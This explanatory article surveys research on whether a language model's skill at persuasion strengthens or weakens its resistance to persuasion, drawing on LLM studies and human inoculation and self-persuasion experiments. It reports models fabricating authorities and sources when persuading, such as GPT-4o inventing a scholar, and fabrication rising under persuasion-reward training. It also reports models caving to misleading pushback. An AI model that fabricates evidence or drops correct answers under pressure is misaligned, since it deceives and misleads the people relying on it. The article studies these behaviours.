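# Does skill at arguing make a language model better or worse at resisting arguments?

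## What arguing well and resisting arguments mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It can argue for almost any position, and according to *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), such models now rival people at persuasion. Models can also be persuaded. By insisting on a wrong date, a user or another model can often get a model to abandon the right one. Until recently, researchers mostly studied the ability to persuade and the ability to resist persuasion separately. The connection matters in practice because developers train models to negotiate, sell and debate, and that training could make a model harder to mislead, make it easier to mislead, or have no effect.

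In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's model GPT-4o on both sides of a conversation about the German writer Eugen Roth, who worked in Munich. As persuader, GPT-4o had to argue that Roth worked in Paris. It wrote as an authority ("As a recognized scholar specializing in European cultural history, I can affirm") and cited a Paris institute and a journal study. GPT-4o then received this message as listener and accepted the claim. It had made up the scholar as persuader, but nothing in the message revealed this to the listener. When the persuader instead gave many reasons, from the city's artistic heritage to its fashion, the listener did not accept the claim. For another false claim, that the Royal Society of British Artists has Thai as its official language, giving many reasons worked better than writing as a scholar.

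### One set of weights, two jobs

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Given some text, the procedure uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model writes a case for Paris by repeating these steps many times. It judges the case in the same way but with fewer repetitions, by continuing a text that now contains the argument and a question. That continuation is its answer. Saying that a model "accepts" an argument means only that its answer afterwards agrees with the argument's conclusion. The same weights produce both the argument and the verdict, though each may depend mostly on different parts of them.

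Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, the training program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make each next token in the text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the assistant is always the persuader.

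With reinforcement learning, a model can learn without examples to copy. It makes many attempts at a task, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. What the model learns depends on what the rule rewards. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, scored a persuading model solely by how far it shifted another model's belief, and fabrications per game more than quadrupled. Training for persuasiveness can therefore teach a model to fabricate as well as to argue, and the two might have quite different effects on how the model treats the arguments it receives.

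In self-play, copies of one model take opposing roles and learn from the results, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Some researchers use the term more loosely. In *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game, it means only that one model controls every player. Whichever method a developer uses, training a model for one role changes the weights it also uses for the other. When training one ability changes the other, the effect is called transfer, and it can be harmful or beneficial.

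### How researchers score the two roles

A persuader is a model or person trying to change the answer, opinion or action of another model or person, the persuadee. Persuasiveness is how far a persuader moves persuadees on average, whether or not its claim is true. Susceptibility is how far a persuadee moves on average in response to the arguments it receives. Resistance, which is narrower than low susceptibility, is how often a persuadee keeps a correct answer or a sound decision when given a misleading argument. A model that never changes its answer therefore has perfect resistance, even though it also rejects valid corrections.

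The simplest measure is the success rate. Ju and colleagues measured the share of false claims that the persuadee gave as its answer after reading the persuader's message, and defined resistance as one minus that share. If model A persuades model B of 40% of the claims, A's persuasiveness against B is 40% and B's resistance against A is 60%. Both scores come from the same result, so they can't show whether A argued well or B gave in easily. When a model is tested against itself, both scores belong to that model and must add up to 100%, so a strong persuader always scores as a weak resister. To separate the two skills, researchers can test every model against every other in both roles and average over opponents, as Ju and colleagues did with four models.

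A success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers when a user merely asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the line of pushback and subtracted the changes that still occurred. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, these changes reached 26% on the deeper problems in a set of arithmetic questions and would otherwise have counted as failures of resistance.

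Many claims have no right answer, and a persuadee may shift without switching sides. Bozdag and colleagues therefore asked the persuadee to state its agreement with a claim before and after the conversation, on a scale from 1 (complete opposition) to 5 (complete support), and computed a normalized change in agreement. With *b* for the score before and *a* for the score after:

change = (a − b) / (5 − b) if a is at least b

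change = (a − b) / (b − 1) if a is below b

The denominator is the furthest the persuadee could have moved in the direction it took. A move from 2 to 4 covers two of the three available steps and scores 2/3. A move from 4 to 2 scores −2/3 because the persuader drove the persuadee away. A model's persuasiveness is its average score over persuadees, and its susceptibility is its average score over persuaders. A drawback of this normalization is that a move from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as a move from 1 to 5.

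Elo ratings, which come from chess, suit tournaments. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, used them for a game in which one model plays a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and the other holds 100 dollars that its instructions tell it to protect. A third model reads the conversation and counts the money that changes hands. Each contestant has two ratings, one for persuading and one for resisting, and both start at 1500. Write *P* for the persuader's persuasion rating, *Q* for the holder's resistance rating and *S* for the share of the money extracted. Then:

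expected share E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − P)/400))

new P = P + 24 × (S − E)

Between two newcomers, the persuader's expected share is one half. A persuader that gets 60 of the 100 dollars exceeds that share by 0.1 and gains 2.4 rating points. Against a holder rated 250 points higher, the formula predicts that the persuader will get about 19 dollars, and its rating rises if it gets more.

Ratings of this kind rank models within a role. They can't be used to tell whether a given model is better at persuading or at resisting, because 1500 is only a parity point. *DataTrace* (2026) describes it, for Elo in general, as "not an absolute level of skill". All eight of Sakhawat and Sadab's models ended with a higher rating for resisting than for persuading, by 216 points on average. Under the rating formula, a gap of that size means that the resisting model is expected to lose about 22 of every 100 dollars.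 The gap mostly reflects the design of the game, which makes keeping money easier than talking someone out of it.

The game also defines resistance broadly. A holder that gives ten dollars in response to an honest appeal counts as failing to resist, even though it departed from its instructions without being misled. Sadab and colleagues, who ran the same game with fifteen models, concede that their scores may partly measure how strictly each model follows the instruction to keep the money.

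### Discernment and response bias

None of these scores shows whether a persuadee can tell a good argument from a bad one. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, came closer by testing models in both directions. When a model had answered correctly, they argued for a wrong answer (misleading persuasion), and when it had answered wrongly, they argued for the right one (corrective persuasion). On questions of professional knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave up 97% of its correct answers after three rounds of misleading persuasion and fixed 99% of its mistakes after three rounds of corrective persuasion. Together, these figures describe a model that agrees with nearly everything, so the 99% alone would give too favorable a picture of its openness to correction.

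Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose that every argument leaves the persuadee with some amount of evidence in its favour. Sound arguments leave more on average than misleading ones, but the amounts vary, so that the two bell curves overlap. The persuadee accepts an argument when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two quantities then describe its behaviour:

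- d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures discernment, which is accepting sound arguments and rejecting misleading ones.
- c is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. It measures response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting everything. Negative values mean ready acceptance and positive values ready refusal.

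Both follow from two observable shares. If the persuadee accepts a share *H* of sound arguments and a share *F* of misleading ones, then, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out for language models,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of misleading ones. After its developers train it to resist persuasion, those rates fall to 50% and 14%. The last row of the table adds a model that, unlike this one, learned to tell sound arguments from misleading ones.

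| | Sound arguments accepted | Misleading arguments accepted | Resistance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After training | 50% | 14% | 86% | 1.08 | +0.54 |
| Better judgment | 80% | 14% | 86% | 1.92 | +0.12 |

Training has raised resistance from 60% to 86%, but the model distinguishes good arguments from bad no better than before. Its curves have not moved, but its threshold has risen, so it now rejects half of the sound arguments too. Given equal numbers of both kinds, it would have handled 70% of them correctly before training and 68% after. A developer who tested it only on misleading arguments would report a large success and could not distinguish the second row from the third. Tan and colleagues' training method, which rewards accepting corrections as well as refusing falsehoods, is one response to this problem.

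The pattern in this invented example also occurs in real models. Dong and colleagues studied how models decide whether a situation calls for action, such as using a tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool and Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, yet their accuracy was almost the same (65% and 64%, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it should not). The researchers also altered a model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this shifted the threshold for acting with no significant change in sensitivity, their term for discernment in this task. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the threshold. These results show that training can move the two quantities separately, but deciding whether to use a tool such as a dehumidifier is very different from weighing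 an argument, so they don't show how often persuasion training has this effect.

The theory assumes that pressure towards yes or no shifts the threshold, c, but does not change d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models' judgments of texts and found that it held approximately. The paper treats the threshold as a property of the model and the prompt together, so a value of c measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. A similar difficulty arises in research on inoculation, which builds people's resistance by exposing them to weakened misleading arguments together with their refutation. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for response bias because earlier studies had found that inoculation may incline people to call any statement false.

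### Four questions and three views

The question "Does skill at arguing improve resistance?" can mean four things. The first is whether the two abilities go together across existing models, so that better persuaders also resist arguments better. A researcher can answer this by running a tournament between models and correlating their persuasion and resistance scores. A positive correlation would not show that one ability improves the other, since larger and better-trained models may simply be better at both.

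Finding out whether training one ability changes the other requires testing the same model before and after training. The result can differ from the pattern across models, even within one study. Among Sadab and colleagues' fifteen agents, success as persuader and success as holder were uncorrelated (r = 0.14). But when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on persuasive dialogues, the share of its money it gave away as holder rose from 12% to 84%. Only two of the fifteen agents were models they had fine-tuned, and differences in how the other thirteen were trained can easily hide the effect of training on a single model. The experiment also doesn't show why the model became easier to persuade. Its training dialogues contained almost no refusals, and the study had no comparison set that included some, so the change may be due to the missing refusals rather than to any gain in persuasive skill.

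Arguing well and resisting arguments may or may not use the same internal processes. Both abilities rely on the same set of weights, but a network can use different parts for different tasks. The title of *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) names "A Few Attention Heads", components that select which earlier words the model draws on at each step, but this concerns only how a model is persuaded. Someone would also have to trace how a model persuades, and then show that interfering with any shared parts changes both abilities.

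Finally, arguing a side may change how a model responds to the next argument, even without training, because the model's own words are now part of the text from which it computes its reply. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people come to believe a position by arguing for it. Huang and Zhang found a weak but related effect in models. Averaged over nine models, the effect of a user's contrary opinion was 3.1 percentage points smaller when the conversation already contained the model's own reasons for its answer than when it contained only the answer. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction. The reasons in that experiment supported answers the models already leaned towards, so the situation differs from arguing an assigned falsehood about Eugen Roth.

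There are three competing views. The first is that skill at arguing protects a model, because whatever allows it to construct a misleading argument also helps it find the flaw in one. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) supports this only indirectly, since its finding is about generalization rather than resistance. The second is that the skill weakens resistance. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a "persuader-persuadable duality" after finding that the most persuasive models were among the most easily persuaded. The third is that the two abilities are separate, which is how Sakhawat and Sadab interpret the weak and statistically insignificant correlation (0.33) between them in eight models.

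## The case that skill at arguing protects

The case that skill at arguing protects a model is that writing a misleading argument takes the same knowledge as rejecting one. A persuader that has to place Eugen Roth in Paris can't rely on the facts, so it must find a substitute that readers will accept, such as an invented scholar or a journal that nobody will look up. To choose well, it must know which tricks readers fall for and which objections would expose them.

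In a courtroom, the advocate who knows the tricks and the juror who has to see through them are different people. A language model uses one set of weights in both roles, so whatever it has learned about misleading arguments as a persuader is still in the network when it listens. For this knowledge to protect the model, three things have to happen:

1. Learning to persuade leaves the model with information about arguments: which premise a conclusion depends on, which tactics cover for a missing premise, and what reply would defeat the case.
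2. When the model reads someone else's argument, the text sets off the computations that use this information.
3. The result affects the answer, so that the model rejects misleading arguments and still accepts sound ones.

Shared weights guarantee only that the information is available. Whether the network uses it depends on the text it is processing, and an instruction to write a persuasive message is very different from a message someone else has written. A model could therefore have the knowledge and not use it when reading an argument, which may be what happened when GPT-4o accepted its own message about Roth. A defender of the protective view can answer that nothing in the conversation prompted GPT-4o to check the claim, and that a model that reasons at length before answering has more chance to find the flaw.

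Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for more than sixty years, and their experiments give the protective view most of its support.

### Knowing the tactics and using the knowledge

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a paper in consumer research, proposes that people build up beliefs about persuasion over their lives: what salespeople and advertisers want, which tactics they use, why the tactics work and how to respond. People combine these beliefs with what they know about the topic and the persuader. They use the same knowledge to persuade others, and they switch between the two roles constantly in daily life. The theory also predicts a "change of meaning" when people recognize a tactic. For example, once a customer sees a compliment as a sales tactic, it becomes a reason to be wary of the seller.

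Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people use what they know about persuasion. Customers busy dealing with a salesperson were less likely than onlookers to suspect an ulterior motive, and they judged the salesperson more sincere. When the motive was easy to see, both groups took it into account. Presumably the customers knew as much about selling as the onlookers did but had less attention to spare for using that knowledge.

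### Refuting an argument before the attack comes

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory around 1960 by analogy with vaccination. To test it, McGuire and Papageorgis looked for beliefs that almost all students held and had rarely heard questioned, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after every meal. They expected these truisms to be easy to overturn because nobody had had a reason to practise defending them.

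In their 1961 experiment, students first worked on a defence of a truism and two days later read a strong attack on it. The refutational defence dealt with the arguments that the attack was going to use. Some students read a finished refutation. Others received a one-sentence argument against the truism and a blank space in which to refute it, with or without an outline to work from. The supportive defence contained only arguments in favour of the truism, which students again either read or wrote. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, reprints the average belief after the attack, on a scale where 15 means complete acceptance:

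| What the student did | Refutational defence | Supportive defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | 11.51 | 7.47 |
| Read it and underlined key clauses | 11.13 | 7.63 |
| Wrote it from an outline | 9.19 | 7.94 |
| Wrote it without an outline | 9.46 | 6.53 |

Belief was 12.62 when students read neither a defence nor an attack, and 6.64 when they read the attack without a defence. Reading a refutation prevented about four fifths of this drop, and writing one prevented a little under half. Supportive arguments prevented very little of it.

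Rehearsing the case for one's own side (the supportive defence) barely helped, whereas dealing with the opposing case did. This gives the protective view some support, because a persuader who can build misleading arguments knows the opposing case. But the students who had to write their own refutations did worse than those who received one. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, gives the likely reason that the students wrote poor refutations. About half of those without an outline produced one defensive argument or none, and those with an outline mostly paraphrased it. The experiment therefore compared a competent refutation with a feeble one, and provides little evidence about how a skilled arguer would have fared.

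In a later experiment by McGuire, the attack used arguments that the defence had not covered. Vinson reports that students who had written their refutations resisted this attack better than students who had read them. McGuire had predicted this because a student who faces an objection without a ready-made answer has more reason to look for arguments afterwards, and some of those will apply to objections that nobody has raised yet. A general skill at arguing would have to work against unfamiliar arguments, so this result fits the protective view better than the 1961 table does.

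Protection against unfamiliar arguments also seems to take time. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an experiment in which 168 students at the University of Illinois went through defence and attack in a single session. For the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year, a student might read a refutation of the claim that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities. The attack then either made that claim in a strong form or made a different one, such as that yearly visits encourage hypochondria. When the attack used the argument they had seen refuted, students held their belief at 12.16, close to the 12.44 of students who read nothing. When it used a new argument, the refutation made almost no difference, and their belief fell to 9.96, compared with 9.94 for students who had no defence.

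The result changes when days pass between defence and attack. In an experiment with a week's gap, which Vinson also describes, students who had read a refutation of arguments other than those in the attack ended with a belief score of 8.70, against 5.73 for undefended students. Undefended students rated the credibility of the attack's arguments at 53.7 out of 70. Students who had read a refutation of those same arguments rated it at 45.2, and students who had read a refutation of other arguments gave a similar rating. McGuire's explanation for the delay was that people need time to collect supporting arguments after a refutation shows them that a belief is open to attack. In the single-session experiment, giving students supporting arguments along with the refutation had much of the same effect, raising belief after a new attack from 9.96 to 11.25.

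McGuire's reports omit much of the information needed to calculate effect sizes, so Banas and Rains (2010) left them all out of *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, which pooled later studies. According to *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), the meta-analysis found that inoculation outperformed no treatment by roughly 0.4 standard deviations and supportive arguments by roughly 0.2. Only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with supportive arguments.

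Fransen and colleagues repeated the 1961 experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The effect was clear for the belief that investing in education matters. But for the benefits of antibiotics, where the team reused McGuire's sixty-year-old texts, students who had read a refutation did not differ significantly from those who had read nothing.

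The replication tested only reading. Fransen and colleagues dropped the writing versions partly because they thought reading and writing had produced the same results, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 11.51 and 9.46. They also say that inoculation researchers no longer have participants write their own refutations. The comparison between reading and writing, which bears most directly on skill at arguing, therefore still rests on experiments from the early 1960s.

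### Learning resistance by producing misinformation

*Bad News* is a browser game that puts the player in the persuader's role. For about fifteen minutes, the player runs a fake-news operation, choosing which stories to publish and trying to gain followers while keeping a credibility meter above zero. The player earns a badge for using each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A similar five-minute game, *Go Viral!*, covers three techniques with stories about COVID-19. The designers hoped that people who had used the techniques would later recognize them in real misinformation.

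In 2019 Roozenbeek and van der Linden published a test that they had built into the game *Bad News*. About 14,000 players volunteered to rate the reliability of the same five news items before and after playing. Taken at face value, the results show that players became better at telling false items from true ones, since ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.3 standard deviations while ratings of the two true items changed by at most 0.04.

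Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that average ratings can't separate discernment from response bias, and reanalysed the data from five papers on the two games. The players had used seven-point scales, so the researchers could treat each point in turn as the threshold for "true" and plot the share of true items above it against the share of false items above it. The area under the resulting curve measures discernment. It is the probability that a player rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half, and it runs from .5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect sorting. Unlike d′, it does not assume two bell curves of equal width. For response bias they used an index that runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people become readier to call everything false.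 These are some of the results:

| Group | People | Discernment, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, volunteers in the game | 13,564 | .88, .91 | −.09, .04 |
| *Bad News*, randomized trial | 96 | .73, .75 | .07, .24 |
| Tetris, same trial | 102 | .70, .71 | .03, .07 |
| *Bad News*, more ambiguous items | 480 | .75, .78 | .21, .36 |
| *Bad News*, less ambiguous items | 480 | .83, .84 | .14, .17 |
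| *Go Viral!*, controlled trial | 151 | .86, .89 | .05, .21 |
| Control group, same trial | 235 | .84, .86 | .08, .11 |

Players became significantly more cautious in every group except the one with less ambiguous items. Their discernment improved significantly in only two groups, the large volunteer sample and the *Go Viral!* trial. In the *Go Viral!* trial, the control group improved almost as much.

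Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the volunteers' improvement to the choice of news items. The two true items reported Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's departure from the European Union. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 before playing *Bad News*, and fifteen minutes of play was unlikely to make anyone doubt them. The false items were obscure, such as a pay dispute delaying a season of *Game of Thrones*. In the randomized trial the true items were obscure as well (one was about low television ratings for the Super Bowl), and players lost confidence in true and false items alike. The original report on that trial left out the true items and presented the drop in belief in the false ones as clear support for the game. Four teams have since repeated the trial with more true posts. All four found that the game reduced belief in true and false posts by the same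 or almost the same amount.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed a larger pool of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They also used signal detection theory, reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, and found that games and short videos both improved discernment without increasing response bias. Van der Linden, whose *Bad News* study was among those that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had criticized, was part of the team.

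The two analyses disagree less about discernment than their conclusions suggest. In the earlier reanalysis, discernment rose by .01 to .03 in every game group in the table. A rise of .02 can't be distinguished from chance with 96 players, but a real effect of that size could well be detected with 37,000. So the games probably improve discernment slightly. The disagreement about caution is harder to explain, because the shift towards distrust was large in the original data and appeared again in four replications. Pooled data that include videos and other games may show no such shift on average, even if *Bad News* produces one.

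Learning to produce misinformation would make people more cautious without making them much more discerning, plausibly because true news stories use some of the same techniques, such as emotional language and citing experts. A player who has learned to treat these features as warning signs will trust true stories less, along with false ones. To become more discerning, the player would have to learn to tell honest uses of a technique from dishonest ones, and the games give little practice in that.

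Even a clear gain in discernment would not show that producing misinformation caused it. Players of *Bad News* also learn the names of the techniques, see examples of each and watch the effect on their followers. The control groups played Tetris or did nothing, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these things. Researchers would need a group that studies the same techniques and examples without playing the villain to isolate the effect of the persuader's role. Simchon and colleagues found that videos work too, which suggests that the role may matter little, since people who watch a video produce nothing. *Bad News* players don't produce much either, because they mostly choose among options that the designers wrote.

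Feedback seems to matter more. Researchers added exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, and players learned from these exercises whether they had judged news items correctly. Discernment rose well beyond what the games achieved alone, mainly because players got better at recognizing real news.

Fransen and colleagues also point out that McGuire's defences strengthened a particular belief by refuting arguments against it, while these games train people to recognize manipulation on any topic. They warn that people may recognize a message as manipulative and still let it change their beliefs. If so, a persuader could recall the relevant knowledge at the right moment and still be persuaded.

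### Good liars and lie detection

Another way to look for a link between the two skills is to measure both in the same people. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) did this for lying in *You Can't Kid a Kidder*. In small groups, participants took turns making true or false statements about their own opinions while the others judged whether to believe them. The researchers used signal detection theory to score each participant both as a liar and as a judge.

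People who were good at telling lies from truths also tended to make statements that others found hard to classify. Neither skill was related to the researchers' measures of intelligence and emotional ability, so general cleverness doesn't obviously explain the correlation. The researchers proposed that a single ability underlies both skills. Three years later, in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, much the same team used the group task again and found the same correlation.

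Of all the human evidence, this comes closest to what the protective view claims, because it measures discernment and finds it in the people who are best at deceiving. But it is a correlation, since nobody trained the participants to lie and then checked whether they had become better at catching liars. The causation could run the other way, with people who notice what gives liars away being better able to control their own behaviour. Lying about one's opinion is also different from arguing for a false conclusion, and the judges had a speaker's face and voice to go on but very little argument.

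### From people to models

In McGuire's explanation of inoculation, people become worried about a belief they had taken for granted and look for arguments to support it in the time between the defence and the attack. A model does nothing between conversations, and its weights don't change until someone trains it again. Putting a refutation in a model's prompt would correspond to the reading condition, but that tests how well the model uses a text someone else has supplied. The nearest counterpart to the delay is the reasoning that many current models do before they answer. A model skilled at arguing could use that reasoning to write the counterargument itself, and it would probably write a competent one, unlike the students who were given blank sheets.

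It also matters how familiar the attack is. McGuire doubted that the results would hold for controversial beliefs, because people who hold those already expect attacks and have answers ready. A language model is in much the same position on most well-known disputes, since its training text contains both sides at length. Even the original truisms no longer qualify as truisms, because none reached the average belief score of 13 that Fransen and colleagues required when they tested them on students. A fact such as the city where Eugen Roth worked is much closer to a truism in McGuire's sense. Hardly anyone has disputed it, so the training text contains no refutation, and the model would have to rely on general knowledge of how people fake evidence. Inoculation gave students the least protection in this situation, when the argument was new and they had no time to prepare.

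*Bad News* is relevant to language models mainly for its pitfalls. A test of whether writing misinformation teaches a model to spot it has to include true messages that use the same tactics and are as obscure as the false ones. Persuasion training also lacks most of what the games provide. A model rewarded whenever it persuades its listener learns which messages work, but it isn't taught what the tactics are called or what is wrong with them. Self-play between an attacker and a defender is closer to the games that give feedback, because the defender gets a signal when it has been fooled.

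The correlation between lying and lie detection has a direct counterpart in a comparison across models, but general ability is much harder to rule out as the explanation among models than among Wright, Berry and Bird's participants.

Campbell and Kirmani's work on distracted customers suggests a test of the weakest step in the argument. If models gain protective knowledge by learning to persuade but fail to use it, a short reminder that the other party may be trying to mislead them should improve their discernment, and it should help skilled persuaders more than unskilled ones. If the reminder only makes every model more suspicious of everything, the models probably never had that knowledge.

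## The case that skill at arguing weakens resistance

The protective view assumes that a persuader who builds a misleading case still knows that it is misleading. But people often stop recognizing this because arguing for a position moves their own opinion towards it, an effect called self-persuasion. Skill at arguing could also go with weak judgment because good arguers may use their skill to defend whatever they already believe, including their mistakes. And training a language model to do what people ask could make it ready both to argue any side and to agree with whoever is speaking, without either habit causing the other.

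### Arguing a side moves the arguer

Irving Janis and Bert King had noticed that debaters often came to agree with positions they had initially opposed. Joseph (1970), in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, describes the experiment they published in 1954. Participants estimated how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year and when someone would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some of them had to present others with a persuasive message on one of these topics, while a comparison group received the same message passively. On two of the topics, the speakers' estimates moved significantly further towards the message than the comparison group's did. On the third, both groups' estimates moved about equally, though the speakers who changed theirs tended to be more confident in the new ones.

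Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, report that in Janis and King's work, people who improvised a speech changed their opinion more than people who heard one or who read out a prepared text while concentrating on the delivery. Janis and King's explanation was that improvisers convince themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it. If that is right, skilled arguers should be the most likely to convince themselves, because they think up better arguments.

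Festinger and Carlsmith found the evidence for this explanation inconclusive and tested another. Stanford students spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them money to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who had not told anyone this rated the tasks at −0.45 on average, compared with +1.35 for those paid one dollar and −0.05 for those paid twenty. Festinger and Carlsmith theorized that people feel an uncomfortable conflict, or dissonance, between what they believe and what they have said, and reduce it by changing the belief. Twenty dollars is a good enough reason for a small lie, so it leaves little conflict to reduce. Both paid groups had to make the same points, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to the arguments. On this theory, belief change depends on how freely someone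 seems to have taken the position, and skill at arguing has no obvious role.

### Debaters assigned a side at random

The participants in those experiments were not especially skilled at arguing and had little reason to care about the outcome. For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed people who had both the skill and a reason to care, 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round the debaters learned the motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and had 15 minutes to prepare. A random draw determined who argued for the motion and who argued against it, so any average difference in opinion between the two sides must come from the assignment.

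Just before and right after the debate, debaters stated how likely they thought it was that certain factual claims were true. Each claim would help one side, and one concerned the share of British survey respondents who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their motion's supporters would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured how strong they thought the case was regardless of who argued it. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table gives the gap between debaters arguing for the motion and those arguing against it.

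| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case for the motion | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the donation gap before the debate. Listening to the other side for an hour did little to close them, even though debaters at the online tournaments could afterwards name more arguments for the opposing side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). When the online tournaments ended on the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

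These effects are real but modest. Averaged over the three measures and put on a common scale, they are 21% of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among debaters with below-median experience and 4.1 among the more experienced, and splitting debaters by past success gave a similar result. Confidence in the assigned side was about as biased in experienced debaters as in the others. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference, but the evidence on factual beliefs is against the idea that skill makes self-persuasion worse.

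There is better evidence for a different link between skill and self-persuasion, which is that believing a case helps a speaker argue it. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they drew. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, summarizes laboratory work by two of the same researchers. In that work, people grew more confident that they had done well on a test when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others of it. When the researchers altered people's confidence directly, the more confident people were more persuasive. If conviction makes a speaker persuasive, then practice that rewards persuading may also reward believing one's own case. It is unclear whether this happens in a language model, since a model can argue for a claim in a confident tone and still give a different answer when someone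 asks it for the facts.

### Models that have just made a case

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a version of the dissonance experiment. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin on four seven-point questions, including his overall leadership and effect on Russia. The researchers told the model that the ratings were an unrelated task and asked it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge of the world.

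The ratings followed the essay anyway. In a second study with 900 runs, half of the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay and half told it that it could choose freely, while mentioning that one kind would be more useful. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
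| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The researchers saw two processes at work. One was that a model continues the text in front of it, so praise makes further praise more probable. They called this a context window effect, after the stretch of text a model can draw on at once. This effect shouldn't depend on whether the prompt mentions a choice, but the gap between the two essays grew from 1.76 to 2.32 when the prompt mentioned one. Differences in the essays' quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5, didn't explain the growth. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

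In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues objected that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, even if the model has nothing like a self. A sentence about free choice is one such feature. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues denied having treated the model as sentient and presented new data against the explanation that the prompt's context changed the answers.

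The dispute about the self matters little for the question of resistance, because text the model had just written moved its next answer, whatever the reason. About three quarters of the gap appeared when the model was only following orders, a situation in which people usually change their views very little. The effect sizes, which Lehr and colleagues describe as far larger than those in human experiments, need more caution because an effect size divides the shift in answers by their spread. Among people, that spread includes differences of upbringing and politics, but among repeated runs of one model it includes only the randomness in picking words, so a fairly small shift can produce an enormous effect size.

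Newer work complicates the finding. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language-model agents to simulate participants in classic experiments on attitude change. It compared agents instructed to reason as a psychological theory describes with a minimal agent that had no such instructions, and the minimal agent showed no attitude change in any condition. Simulating a participant is a different task from a model giving its own rating of Putin, so the two results can both hold. Together they suggest that self-persuasion in models depends heavily on the set-up.

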